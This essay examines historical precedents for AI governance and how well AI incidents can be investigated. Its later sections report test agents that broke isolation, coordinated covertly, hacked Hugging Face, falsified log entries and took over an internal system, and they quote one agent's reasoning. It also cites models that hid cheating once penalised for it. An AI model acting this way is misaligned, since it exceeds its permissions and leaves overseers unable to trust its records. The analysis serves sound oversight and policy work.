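# Historical reform precedents in AI governance proposals

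## The argument from precedent and the five institutions it borrows from

Proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) often copy an institution that was created to deal with an earlier danger. The usual models are the US accident investigator, aviation's confidential reporting system, the hotline between Moscow and Washington, the international nuclear inspectorate and the US drug regulator. Each serves as a *precedent*, a past institution or reform that people cite as a reason to expect a similar one to work for AI.

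After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signatories asked President Trump for an investigation with independent auditors. Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) called on Congress to open its own inquiry and consider binding safeguards. In September, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI named the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) as a model for a federal body that would investigate serious AI incidents, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026).

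Arnold and Llerena begin by pointing out that when planes crash, trains derail or chemical plants explode, expert investigators arrive with the legal power to compel evidence, whereas no agency has both the mandate and the expertise to do this for AI. This establishes a gap, but it takes further argument to show that a copy of the NTSB would fill it.

### The argument, premise by premise

In full, the argument from precedent runs as follows:

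1. The original institution reduced harm in its own field.
2. It did so because certain *preconditions* held, that is, facts about the original setting without which the institution would not have worked as it did.
3. AI meets those preconditions, or has substitutes for them.
4. No other difference between the two fields defeats the comparison.
5. Therefore a similar institution would reduce harm from AI.

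Premise 1 is a causal claim, but deaths in an industry can fall after a reform because the technology improved in the same years. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that some of the researchers acknowledge this weakness in their own arguments. They note that history provides no direct counterfactual and that one case is a sample of one. The shortage of cases also weakens premise 2, because any institution that succeeded did so under many circumstances at once, and a historian has to judge which of them mattered.

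Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright asks the general question of how evidence that a policy worked in a good study can support a prediction that it will work in a new setting. Her examples of good evidence are randomised trials. Advocates of an AI institution have weaker evidence to start from, because no trial ever compared airlines with and without an accident investigator.

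The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tracks fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium that can sustain a weapon's chain reaction. AI chips are harder to detect because, unlike fissile material, they do not give off radiation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes unique chip identifiers, a registry and random audits. If these substitutes worked well enough, the lack of radiation would not invalidate the comparison.

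Premise 4 is hard to defend because it is open-ended, covering differences unrelated to a missing precondition. One example from the works Hatz reviewed is the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone who has them can copy. Nuclear material has no direct parallel to this. Inspectors could account for every chip in the world and still fail to contain a model whose weights had leaked.

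Separating the premises also helps to sort objections. Belfield answers three criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": that the IAEA itself has failed, that AI is intangible software whereas nuclear material is physical, and that governments do not agree about the danger as they did in 1957. The first is an objection to premise 1 and the other two are objections to premise 3, and answering one does not answer the others. For example, Belfield replies to the intangibility objection that training the largest models takes enormous amounts of equipment and electricity, which outsiders can see. Doubts about the IAEA's record have to be addressed with separate evidence on what its inspections achieved.

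There is also some simple arithmetic to bear in mind. If a reader gives each of the four premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, and treats them as independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 per cent. Real premises are not independent and nobody has good numbers for them, but an argument whose every step looks fairly safe can still be a weak one. (Its conclusion may be true all the same. An AI investigator might do good for reasons that owe nothing to aviation.)

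### Three uses of a precedent

Appeals to history differ in how many of the four premises they need. Some advocates treat the original as a *template* and copy its tasks and powers more or less whole. A template needs all four premises, and premise 3 must hold for each precondition that the original depended on. Belfield's International AI Agency would set standards, monitor and inspect, and spread access to the technology, the three tasks Belfield identifies in the IAEA. An agreement on chips would support it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA. Arnold and Llerena also use a template, but they would adapt it for AI with clear triggers for opening an investigation, limits on the investigation's scope and protection for some confidential information.

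Other writers borrow single functions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines how governments could oversee AI models while people are using them. It borrows the customer identity checks in anti-money-laundering rules, drug safety's reporting of side effects to a regulator, and aviation's separation of reporting from legal liability. Ansari writes that none of the three maps onto AI one-to-one. Borrowing a single function requires narrower versions of the same premises. The function must have reduced harm, and AI needs to meet only that function's preconditions.

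Borrowing a part is also difficult, however, because the part has to work without the institution that surrounded it. In Ansari's account of aviation, airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate bodies, and without that separation operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators to politicise them. A country that copied the reporting form but not the separate investigator might get very few honest reports.

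Using a precedent as an *illustration* commits a writer to the least. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that, before the breach, some AI security experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would push governments to act. The phrase refers to the 1979 American reactor accident to convey a kind of event, and people can use it without believing that nuclear-style regulation would suit AI.

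Hatz's central finding is that much of the nuclear literature works in this looser way. Researchers use nuclear history for concepts such as deterrence, for warnings, and for proof that serious people once considered radical ideas. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have placed dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, so it reduced no harm and premise 1 is false of it, but it still shows that governments once discussed giving up that much control. A researcher who uses a precedent as a warning accepts premise 2 but denies premise 3, arguing that the original worked because of a condition that AI lacks, so a copy would probably fail.

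Hatz thinks critics who dismiss nuclear comparisons because the two fields differ overlook these uses. This is a fair defence of using the comparison as an illustration or a warning, but it does not support using it as a template, for which the differences are just as damaging as before.

### The five originals

The five institutions differ greatly in the power they exercise, as the table shows. ASRS is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, the US scheme for confidential reports, and the FDA is the Food and Drug Administration.

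| Original | Year | Event usually credited | Power exercised | AI proposal that borrows from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | 1967 | No single crash; founding of the Department of Transportation | Compels evidence, publishes a probable cause | Arnold and Llerena's federal AI investigator |
| ASRS | 1976 | Crash of TWA Flight 514, 1974 | Compels nobody; strips names and shares reports | Incident reporting apart from liability, in Ansari |
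| Moscow–Washington hotline | 1963 | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Compels nobody; carries messages | A US–China line for AI incidents |
| IAEA | 1957 | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, 1953 | Inspects nuclear material under agreements with states | Belfield's International AI Agency |
| FDA premarket approval | 1938, 1962 | Elixir sulfanilamide deaths; thalidomide | Bars a drug from sale until the evidence suffices | An "FDA for AI" that approves models before release |

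Only the FDA can keep a product from the public. The NTSB can demand records and testimony, but when it has finished it recommends changes and leaves others to order them. The IAEA's *safeguards*, the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which it checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, depend on the agreement of the state that it inspects. Someone who calls for AI to learn "from aviation" or "from nuclear" may therefore be asking for a great deal of public authority or for almost none. (Ansari, for example, cites aviation reporting in general, of which the ASRS is only one part.)

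Proposals also draw on other models. Kahn and Forlini mention one under White House review in July 2026 for a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. Hatz lists others, including the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

### Six preconditions

Six preconditions recur among the five originals, and a proposal to copy one of them for AI inherits at least one of the six.

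The NTSB's work depends on being able to establish causes. Its formal finding, the *probable cause*, states what most likely produced an accident and assigns no legal liability. To reach one, investigators need both access to the evidence and evidence good enough to settle the question. Arnold and Llerena observe that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the July breach did so with OpenAI's consent. Congress could secure access by giving investigators subpoena power, but they still could not establish why a model acted as it did if the surviving records do not show it.

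Confidential reporting needs people who are willing to report. The receiver knows who sent a report but removes the identifying details before anyone else reads it, so a pilot who admits a mistake has less to fear. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) ask whether an AI laboratory that found a dangerous new capability in its own model would tell the world, tell the government in confidence, or quietly patch the model before release. They propose a voluntary national hub for reports. Willingness matters most for a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses leave no victims and often no outside witnesses, so if the people involved keep quiet, a regulator may never learn that anything happened. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*.

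A hotline works only if someone with authority at the other end replies in time to make a difference and does not dismiss the message as a trick. Installing the equipment is easier, since a government can set up its own terminal but cannot make the other side willing to use one.

Nuclear inspection needs *few actors and a chokepoint*, which is an input that every producer requires, few can supply and outsiders can track. Fissile material is the original example. For AI, the candidate is *compute*, the computing power used to train and run models, which comes mainly from specialised chips. An industry can meet one of these conditions without the other. It might consist of five companies that rely on an input inspectors can't track, or of thousands that all buy a single input inspectors can track.

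Premarket approval, under which a company may not sell a product until a regulator has judged the evidence on it sufficient, requires *a product that can be tested*. Tests before sale must predict behaviour in use well enough for the regulator to approve or reject the product. This is easier for drugs because they have a fixed composition and a stated purpose. It is harder for AI because, as Belfield points out, developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Governments have responded by using the amount of compute that went into a model as a rough proxy for its capabilities.

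Finally, there has to be *an available fix*. An investigator who traces a crash to a jamming valve can recommend a different valve because engineers know how to make one. Without that knowledge, the investigation could describe the hazard accurately but not remove it. The requirement is weaker for the FDA, because refusing approval keeps a dangerous drug away from patients even if chemists can't improve it.

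### Showing, arguing and assuming

Advocates vary widely in how well they support the claim that AI meets a precondition, so this section sorts their support into three grades. An author *shows* that a precondition holds by producing evidence about AI itself, such as a measurement, a documented case or a system already in operation. An author *argues for* it by giving reasons that require an inference beyond the evidence. An author *assumes* it when the plan cannot work without it but the author gives no reason to believe it. The grade does not settle whether the precondition holds. Each grade covers a proposal's support for one precondition, so a single paper can receive different grades on different points.

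Ansari comes close to showing that outsiders can track at least some use of AI. Ansari rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use, against the documentation of four large vendors, and finds that fifteen already have commercial technology behind them. A second rater reviewed seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. Ansari is clear that the tools are ready for a cooperative company and an ordinary user, but that none of the twenty is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs its own models. This evidence would support a domestic regulator much better than a treaty between rivals.

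Belfield argues that the AI supply chain has a chokepoint. Many of its steps have between one and three companies, while each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Belfield infers that controlling chips would give control over *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Belfield openly assumes that progress will continue to come in large part from more compute, and names developments that would undermine the argument, including much better algorithms and training spread across many sites. Ansari thinks the link between training compute and capability has already broken at the frontier, because developers now get more out of a model by giving it extra computation and tools after training. The case for an AI inspectorate depends more on this factual disagreement than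 on anything in the history of the IAEA.

The July letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation is an example of assuming. Its signatories wanted an investigation to determine how the breach occurred and how to prevent another. They took for granted that investigators could establish the cause and that a fix existed. Both beliefs may be correct, and a short letter to a president is hardly the place to defend them, but a statute creating a permanent investigator would commit public money and legal powers on the basis of those beliefs.

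## How the NTSB investigates accidents, and proposals to copy it for AI

The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also included the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. Investigators who blamed a crash on a badly certified part were criticising their own department. Congress made the board fully separate from 1975, reasoning that its findings might often be adverse to other agencies and their officials.

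### What the board can and cannot do

The law still protects that separation. Under the U.S. Code's *Civil aircraft accident investigations*, the Secretary of Transportation may take part in an investigation but not in determining the probable cause. The board sends its budget requests and draft testimony to Congress and the White House at the same time, and under the U.S. Code's *Title 49* no other agency can require that it approve them first. But the protection has limits. Local 10's *Trump administration abruptly removes the vice chair of the National Transportation Safety* (2025) reports that the administration dismissed a serving member, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

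The board can subpoena witnesses and documents anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys, it can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued disobedience as contempt. The board's staff may enter an accident site and inspect any related record. They may also require a manufacturer, its suppliers or its parent company to hand over the recordings, any information investigators need to read them, and enough design data for the board to run its own simulations.

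Besides these powers, investigators need the evidence to survive until they arrive. The federal regulation *Preservation of aircraft wreckage, mail, cargo, and records* (eCFR, 2026) requires an aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage and all flight, maintenance and voice recordings until the board takes custody of them or releases them. Nobody may move wreckage before then except to free people, protect it from further damage or protect the public. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident.

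The board's conclusions also have limited legal effect. Under the U.S. Code, litigants may not use any part of a board report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from the accident, though they can use the factual records that investigators compile separately. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out both a report and the parts of an expert's declaration that drew on it. The board's recommendations are not binding either. The Secretary of Transportation must respond within 90 days to each recommendation addressed to the department, but can refuse to adopt it.

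This makes the NTSB different from three things that people sometimes confuse it with. A regulator such as the FAA writes rules and can ground an aircraft. A prosecutor tries to prove that someone broke the law, but NTSB proceedings have "no adverse parties" and do not determine blame, according to the National Agricultural Aviation Association's *NTSB Investigation Process*. An incident database collects accounts of many events, but no one goes out to investigate them.

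### From the crash site to the recommendations

On 31 May 2014 a Gulfstream business jet ran off the end of a runway at Bedford, Massachusetts, and caught fire. All seven people aboard died. The NTSB's investigation took fifteen months and followed the usual steps.

The board first sends a "go team" of specialists. The NTSB (2024) tells companies to expect a command post near the scene, usually in a hotel, and an opening meeting that divides the work among groups. The groups meet every evening to report progress, and lawyers, journalists and company communications staff cannot attend these meetings. A major case can involve more than 100 technical specialists, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

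Investigators also gather facts away from the site, from maintenance records, flight logs and interviews. At Bedford, the recorders showed that the pilots had tried to take off without releasing the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while an aircraft is parked. Data from earlier flights showed that the same pilots had not fully checked the controls before 98 per cent of their previous 175 takeoffs.

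The board's staff then analyse the facts and draft a report. In major cases the members debate it in public and decide by majority vote, and any member may publish a dissent. The Bedford report blamed the crew, but FLYING lists two contributing factors beyond the crew: the gust lock's design, which failed to prevent a takeoff with the lock engaged, and the FAA's failure to notice this when it certified the aircraft. Five recommendations followed, including a retrofit of the lock and changes to certification. A prosecutor might have looked no further than the pilots, who had died, and if the FAA had investigated, it would have had to criticise its own certification of the aircraft.

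In *The Investigative Process*, the NTSB says it aims to finish a case in 12 to 24 months. A United Parcel Service cargo jet crashed in Louisville in November 2025, and when the NTSB (2026) closed its public hearing on the accident the following May, staff still had to prepare the final report. AI companies replace their models faster than that. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported in late August that, about six weeks after the breach, OpenAI had already slowed its most advanced development while it strengthened its safeguards. An AI investigator working at the NTSB's pace could easily deliver its findings after the developer had retired the model. The NTSB can partly remedy this delay by issuing recommendations at any point in an investigation, and an AI investigator would probably need to do so much more often.

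### The party system

The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 accidents in other kinds of transport. It had 416 employees in September 2025, down from a high of 445 in fiscal year 2024, according to its *FY2027 Budget Submission*. To handle this workload, it relies on outside experts. Under the *party system*, it designates companies and other organisations as parties to an investigation, typically the airline, the makers of the airframe and engines, and the pilots' union. The parties supply technical staff who work under the board's direction. The people who designed a part usually understand it best, and they can start on a replacement straight away if it proves faulty.

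The parties' representatives work for a company that may have to pay for the accident. The NTSB guards against this conflict of interest mainly by excluding the parties after the facts have been gathered. Its staff then carry out the analysis alone, according to slides on the National Academies website, though each party may submit its own analysis to the public file. This protects the board's reasoning from the parties' influence, but it cannot do much about facts that a party never supplied.

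The crash of TWA Flight 800 exposed this weakness. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island in July 1996, killing 230 people, and investigators traced the explosion to fuel vapour in the centre tank. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had studied the heating of the same tank on military 747s for the Air Force in 1980. The board did not receive that study until 1999, almost three years into its work. Boeing denied hiding it. Subpoena power was little help, because investigators cannot easily demand a document they don't suspect exists. *Safety in the Skies*, a RAND Corporation review of the NTSB (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), urged the board to strengthen the party process and modernise its investigative methods.

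An AI investigator would probably depend on the developer even more. In aviation the parties have conflicting interests, so an engine maker will readily point out an airline's poor maintenance, and the union will defend the pilots against both. If an AI model misbehaves inside its developer's test environment, the developer may be the only party with any evidence. The July breach was a better case than most because Hugging Face had its own records of the attack and no reason to protect OpenAI. For an incident that never left the laboratory, the obvious substitute for such a party is an outside evaluator such as METR, the non-profit that examined the breach, if the law guarantees it access.

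### The proposals for an AI investigator

Arnold and Llerena made their case in *The Guardian* in September 2026. As Common Dreams quotes them, they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, has the staff to examine the AI systems involved and can bring in outside experts such as METR. They offer developers the triggers, limits on scope and confidentiality rules, and would also give one agency priority so that a company does not face several inquiries into the same event.

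Under existing aviation law, the NTSB may publicly disclose a trade secret to protect health and safety, but it must first notify the company and let it comment. Congress could apply a similar rule to the details of a model's training.

The trigger for an investigation is harder to copy. The NTSB must investigate every civil aircraft accident, which federal rules define by death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An AI trigger that required physical harm would not have covered the July breach. One that included any unauthorised access by an AI agent would have covered it, but might also lead to investigations of many minor cases. Arnold and Llerena are right that the trigger has to be clear, but Congress would still have to choose one.

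Other proposals call for an investigation but not a permanent body to conduct investigations. The letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories sent on 30 July 2026 concerned only the Hugging Face breach. MeriTalk reports that the signatories wanted to know what caused the breach and whether existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and that they hoped the findings would lead to a rules-based process for assessing the risks of advanced AI. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen signed the letter and made a similar demand of Congress the same day. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) argued that the breach had discredited the belief that current practices can contain the most advanced systems.

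Congress may well take this up. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats will control both chambers and their subpoena power from 3 January 2027. House Democrats have signalled plans to use that power on AI companies, according to Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. A committee could use subpoenas to get the evidence, addressing the gap that Arnold and Llerena identify. But its members' parties have positions on AI regulation to defend, and it has neither a standing technical staff nor a duty to investigate the next incident.

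Two bills would adopt parts of the NTSB model. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. It would also require developers to report incidents and preserve model weights and operating data for investigators, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The preservation requirement resembles aviation's rule on wreckage, but the bill's central power is a regulator's power to stop AI systems. The legislative proposal closest to an AI investigator is a bipartisan bill to create a cyber and AI review board, described in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series* (DiMolfetta, 2026). It would revive an American experiment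 that had ended less than two years earlier.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021, after Russian hackers had entered federal agencies through SolarWinds software, President Biden ordered the creation of a cybersecurity review board modelled on the NTSB. PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents* reported early doubts about the plan. Representative Jim Langevin questioned whether the model would work in an unregulated field and preferred to analyse data from many incidents together. Another critic thought the timelines alone made a "cyber NTSB" almost impossible.

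The Department of Homeland Security launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022 with 15 members, who were federal officials and industry experts who kept their other jobs. The board had no subpoena power and depended on companies to cooperate. In 2023 the department asked Congress for a law giving the board limited subpoena power, but Congress did not pass one. The board also had no fixed duty to investigate. President Biden's order told it to begin with the SolarWinds hack, but it instead reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of free software.

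The board published three reviews, on Log4j in 2022, on the hacking group Lapsus$ in 2023 and on Microsoft in April 2024. The Microsoft review is the best evidence of what an investigator can achieve without the power to compel evidence. Chinese hackers had used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and called its security culture inadequate. After repeated questions from the board, Microsoft also corrected its published explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained the key. But the board never established how the key was stolen.

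The board was still useful without subpoena power, at least when the company under review sold a lot of software to the government and had strong reasons to cooperate. OpenAI also gave METR access voluntarily. Neither case is strong evidence of how a company with fewer government contracts or more to hide would behave.

In January 2025 the new Trump administration needed only a departmental memo to dismiss the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation against American telephone companies. A year earlier, the technology executive Tarah Wheeler had told a U.S. Senate committee that the board should be "a critical line in our defenses" against Chinese and Russian attacks.

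Dismissing the cyber board's members ended its reviews because the members conducted the reviews themselves. The NTSB would have been harder to stop. When it lost its vice chair in 2025, it kept its other members and several hundred permanent staff, and the U.S. Code requires only three members for a quorum.

| Feature | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Arnold and Llerena's investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
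| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| Choice of cases | Must investigate every civil aircraft accident | At the government's discretion | Clear triggers |
| Access to evidence | Subpoena, entry and inspection | Voluntary cooperation | Power to compel documents and testimony |
| Staff | About 400 permanent employees | Part-time members with departmental support | Own personnel and outside experts |
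| Use of reports in damages suits | Forbidden by statute | No statutory bar | Not among the features Common Dreams reports |

Arnold and Llerena's design would therefore fix the cyber board's worst defects. They can point to the July breach as support for treating access to evidence as a precondition. The last row of the table deserves more attention. Confidentiality rules that keep rivals from learning how a model works don't stop a plaintiff from using the investigator's conclusions in court. Without a rule against using them in suits for damages, a developer's lawyers would have good reason to advise its engineers to volunteer nothing.

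Criminal law is another difficulty, because the NTSB does not investigate crimes. If an accident turns out to be a criminal act, the police or the FBI take the lead. This is rare in aviation, but an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers has done something that would be a crime if a person did it deliberately, and Hugging Face reported the July breach to law enforcement. If Congress copied the aviation rule unchanged, the new investigator might have to give up the lead in the very cases that prompted its creation. A possible compromise is in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, which lets the NTSB continue its own investigation after it gives up priority.

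### Europe's alternative

The European Union has instead given investigative powers to a regulator, the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also make a company restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

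Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exemption could matter a good deal because one of the models in the July breach was an internal prototype.

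The Commission has stronger powers than the NTSB in almost every respect, but a company that answers its questions is also supplying evidence that could lead to a fine. Unlike today's NTSB, the Commission also helped design the rules and now enforces them. If an incident happened because the AI Act's safety requirements were too weak, the Commission would be judging its own system, much as the NTSB was before 1975.

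On the other hand, the Commission can act on what it learns. The NTSB's recommendations matter largely because the FAA can make them binding on every airline, though it sometimes declines to. Langevin raised this point when he expressed doubt about a cyber board, and it also applies to AI in the United States. An American AI investigator would have to address most of its recommendations to developers, unless Congress also gave some agency the power to enforce them.

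## Whether the causes of an AI incident can be established

With subpoena power, an investigator of AI incidents would get the evidence, but whether that evidence is good enough depends partly on which kind of cause the investigator wants to establish. The "cause" of an accident can mean the sequence of events, the technical mechanism by which one event led to the next, or the organisational decisions that allowed both.

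In the Bedford crash, in which the pilots left the gust lock on, the NTSB established the sequence of events, the mechanism and the organisational cause. The flight recorders showed the sequence. Well-understood physics explained the mechanism, since an aircraft with locked control surfaces cannot raise its nose. Investigators could also test the lock on other Gulfstreams of the same model, which helped them tell whether the fault was in the design or in a single worn part. The organisational cause lay partly in the FAA's certification of the lock.

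### What happened in July 2026

The Hugging Face breach is a useful test of how well investigators can establish the causes of an AI incident. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, cut off from the internet. Outside analysts Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave messages for one another. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files,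 and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Early accounts got the agents' motive wrong. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test and did not know they were hacking. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in writing that the attack lay outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A rule drafted in July from the press coverage would have been based on a mistake. Two months later, METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed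 reliable facts about what people had actually observed AI systems do (Painter, 2026).

The two August reports still disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that they were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues think most of them mainly wanted to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and the agents had already found another way to generate the correct answers. Much of the attack was therefore based on their mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached improperly. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have submitted those answers and received full marks.

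The evidence for this reading is decent but not conclusive. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the apparent reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When it had to choose a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The researchers had no time to check these labels closely and warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The agents' behavior is better evidence than the labels, because agents that could already generate the answers had little to gain by stealing them.

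### The terms of the outside investigation

Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included each agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. They also received a copy of the main message board and about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

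In return, OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed Wijk and colleagues to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim. They state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The limits on scope mattered more. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' first improvised messages in May and their deeper intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and the benchmark's contribution. They agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked.

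Some questions within the scope also went unanswered. Early on 12 July, a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, so they cannot say whether the agents would have achieved their aim or what final answers they would have submitted.

### Why AI may be harder to explain than a crash

Two copies of one model can behave differently in the same situation, so an investigator who asks what "the model" would do is asking how likely it is to act in a given way. More than 90 per cent of the agents active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it, but one looked at the same activity, called it malicious and stayed out. A single agent could also be inconsistent. The agent that found the first way into Hugging Face's servers had earlier vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because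 it considered this social engineering.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to study. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. An investigator who reruns the task 100 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it, because 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.095. If 300 reruns after a repair produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent.

A model's chain of thought may not reveal why it acted, even though it resembles a cockpit voice recording. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites research in which a model's written reasoning did not match the process that produced its answer, and an experiment in which a model penalised for writing about cheating learned to hide the behaviour. There is some reason to trust the July transcripts more. OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought,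 and the agents that tampered with records of their actions showed no sign of trying to alter their reasoning. This makes it less likely that the reasoning was staged, but does not prove that it was complete.

No theory connects a model's training to its later conduct in the way that aerodynamics connects a locked control surface to a failed takeoff. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes that each seemed beneficial might have caused the problem in combination. If the company that made the changes can offer only a hypothesis, an outside investigator with the same documents may not do much better.

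The developer also controls most of the evidence. METR worked under similar terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research rather than an incident. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings but admit to a subtler pressure, as they kept in mind while drafting that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. On the online forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* refused to call the work independent and asked for "NTSB-level access" instead. That criticism is fair about the terms but too harsh about the findings, several of which embarrassed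 OpenAI.

### Why it may be easier

On the other hand, Wijk and colleagues had 1,300 transcripts of what the participants did and wrote, which no crash investigator has ever had. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched for the agent action that had produced each one. They estimate that the transcripts cover a bit over 90 per cent of the relevant activity on the board.

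Stored logs can also reveal AI incidents that nobody noticed at the time, whereas airlines learn of a crash without having to search their records. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed its old test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, as it reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

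However, agents can falsify their logs, which a pilot cannot easily do to a flight recorder in mid-flight. At least 96 of the July transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained actions that agents had falsified. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests, apparently meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Agents had also gained control of the system that held the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way but cannot rule it out.

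There was also too much material for three people to read in six days, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a routine diagnostic, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not point this out. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they doubt they would have noticed. It would have been sensible to check its work with a second model from a different company.

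The ability to run exact copies of a model may be the greatest advantage in investigating AI incidents. A developer can restart the same model with the same instructions and change one thing at a time, whereas an air crash investigator cannot fly the wrecked aircraft again. If the behaviour disappears when the tasks are made solvable, that is evidence that the unsolvable tasks contributed to it.

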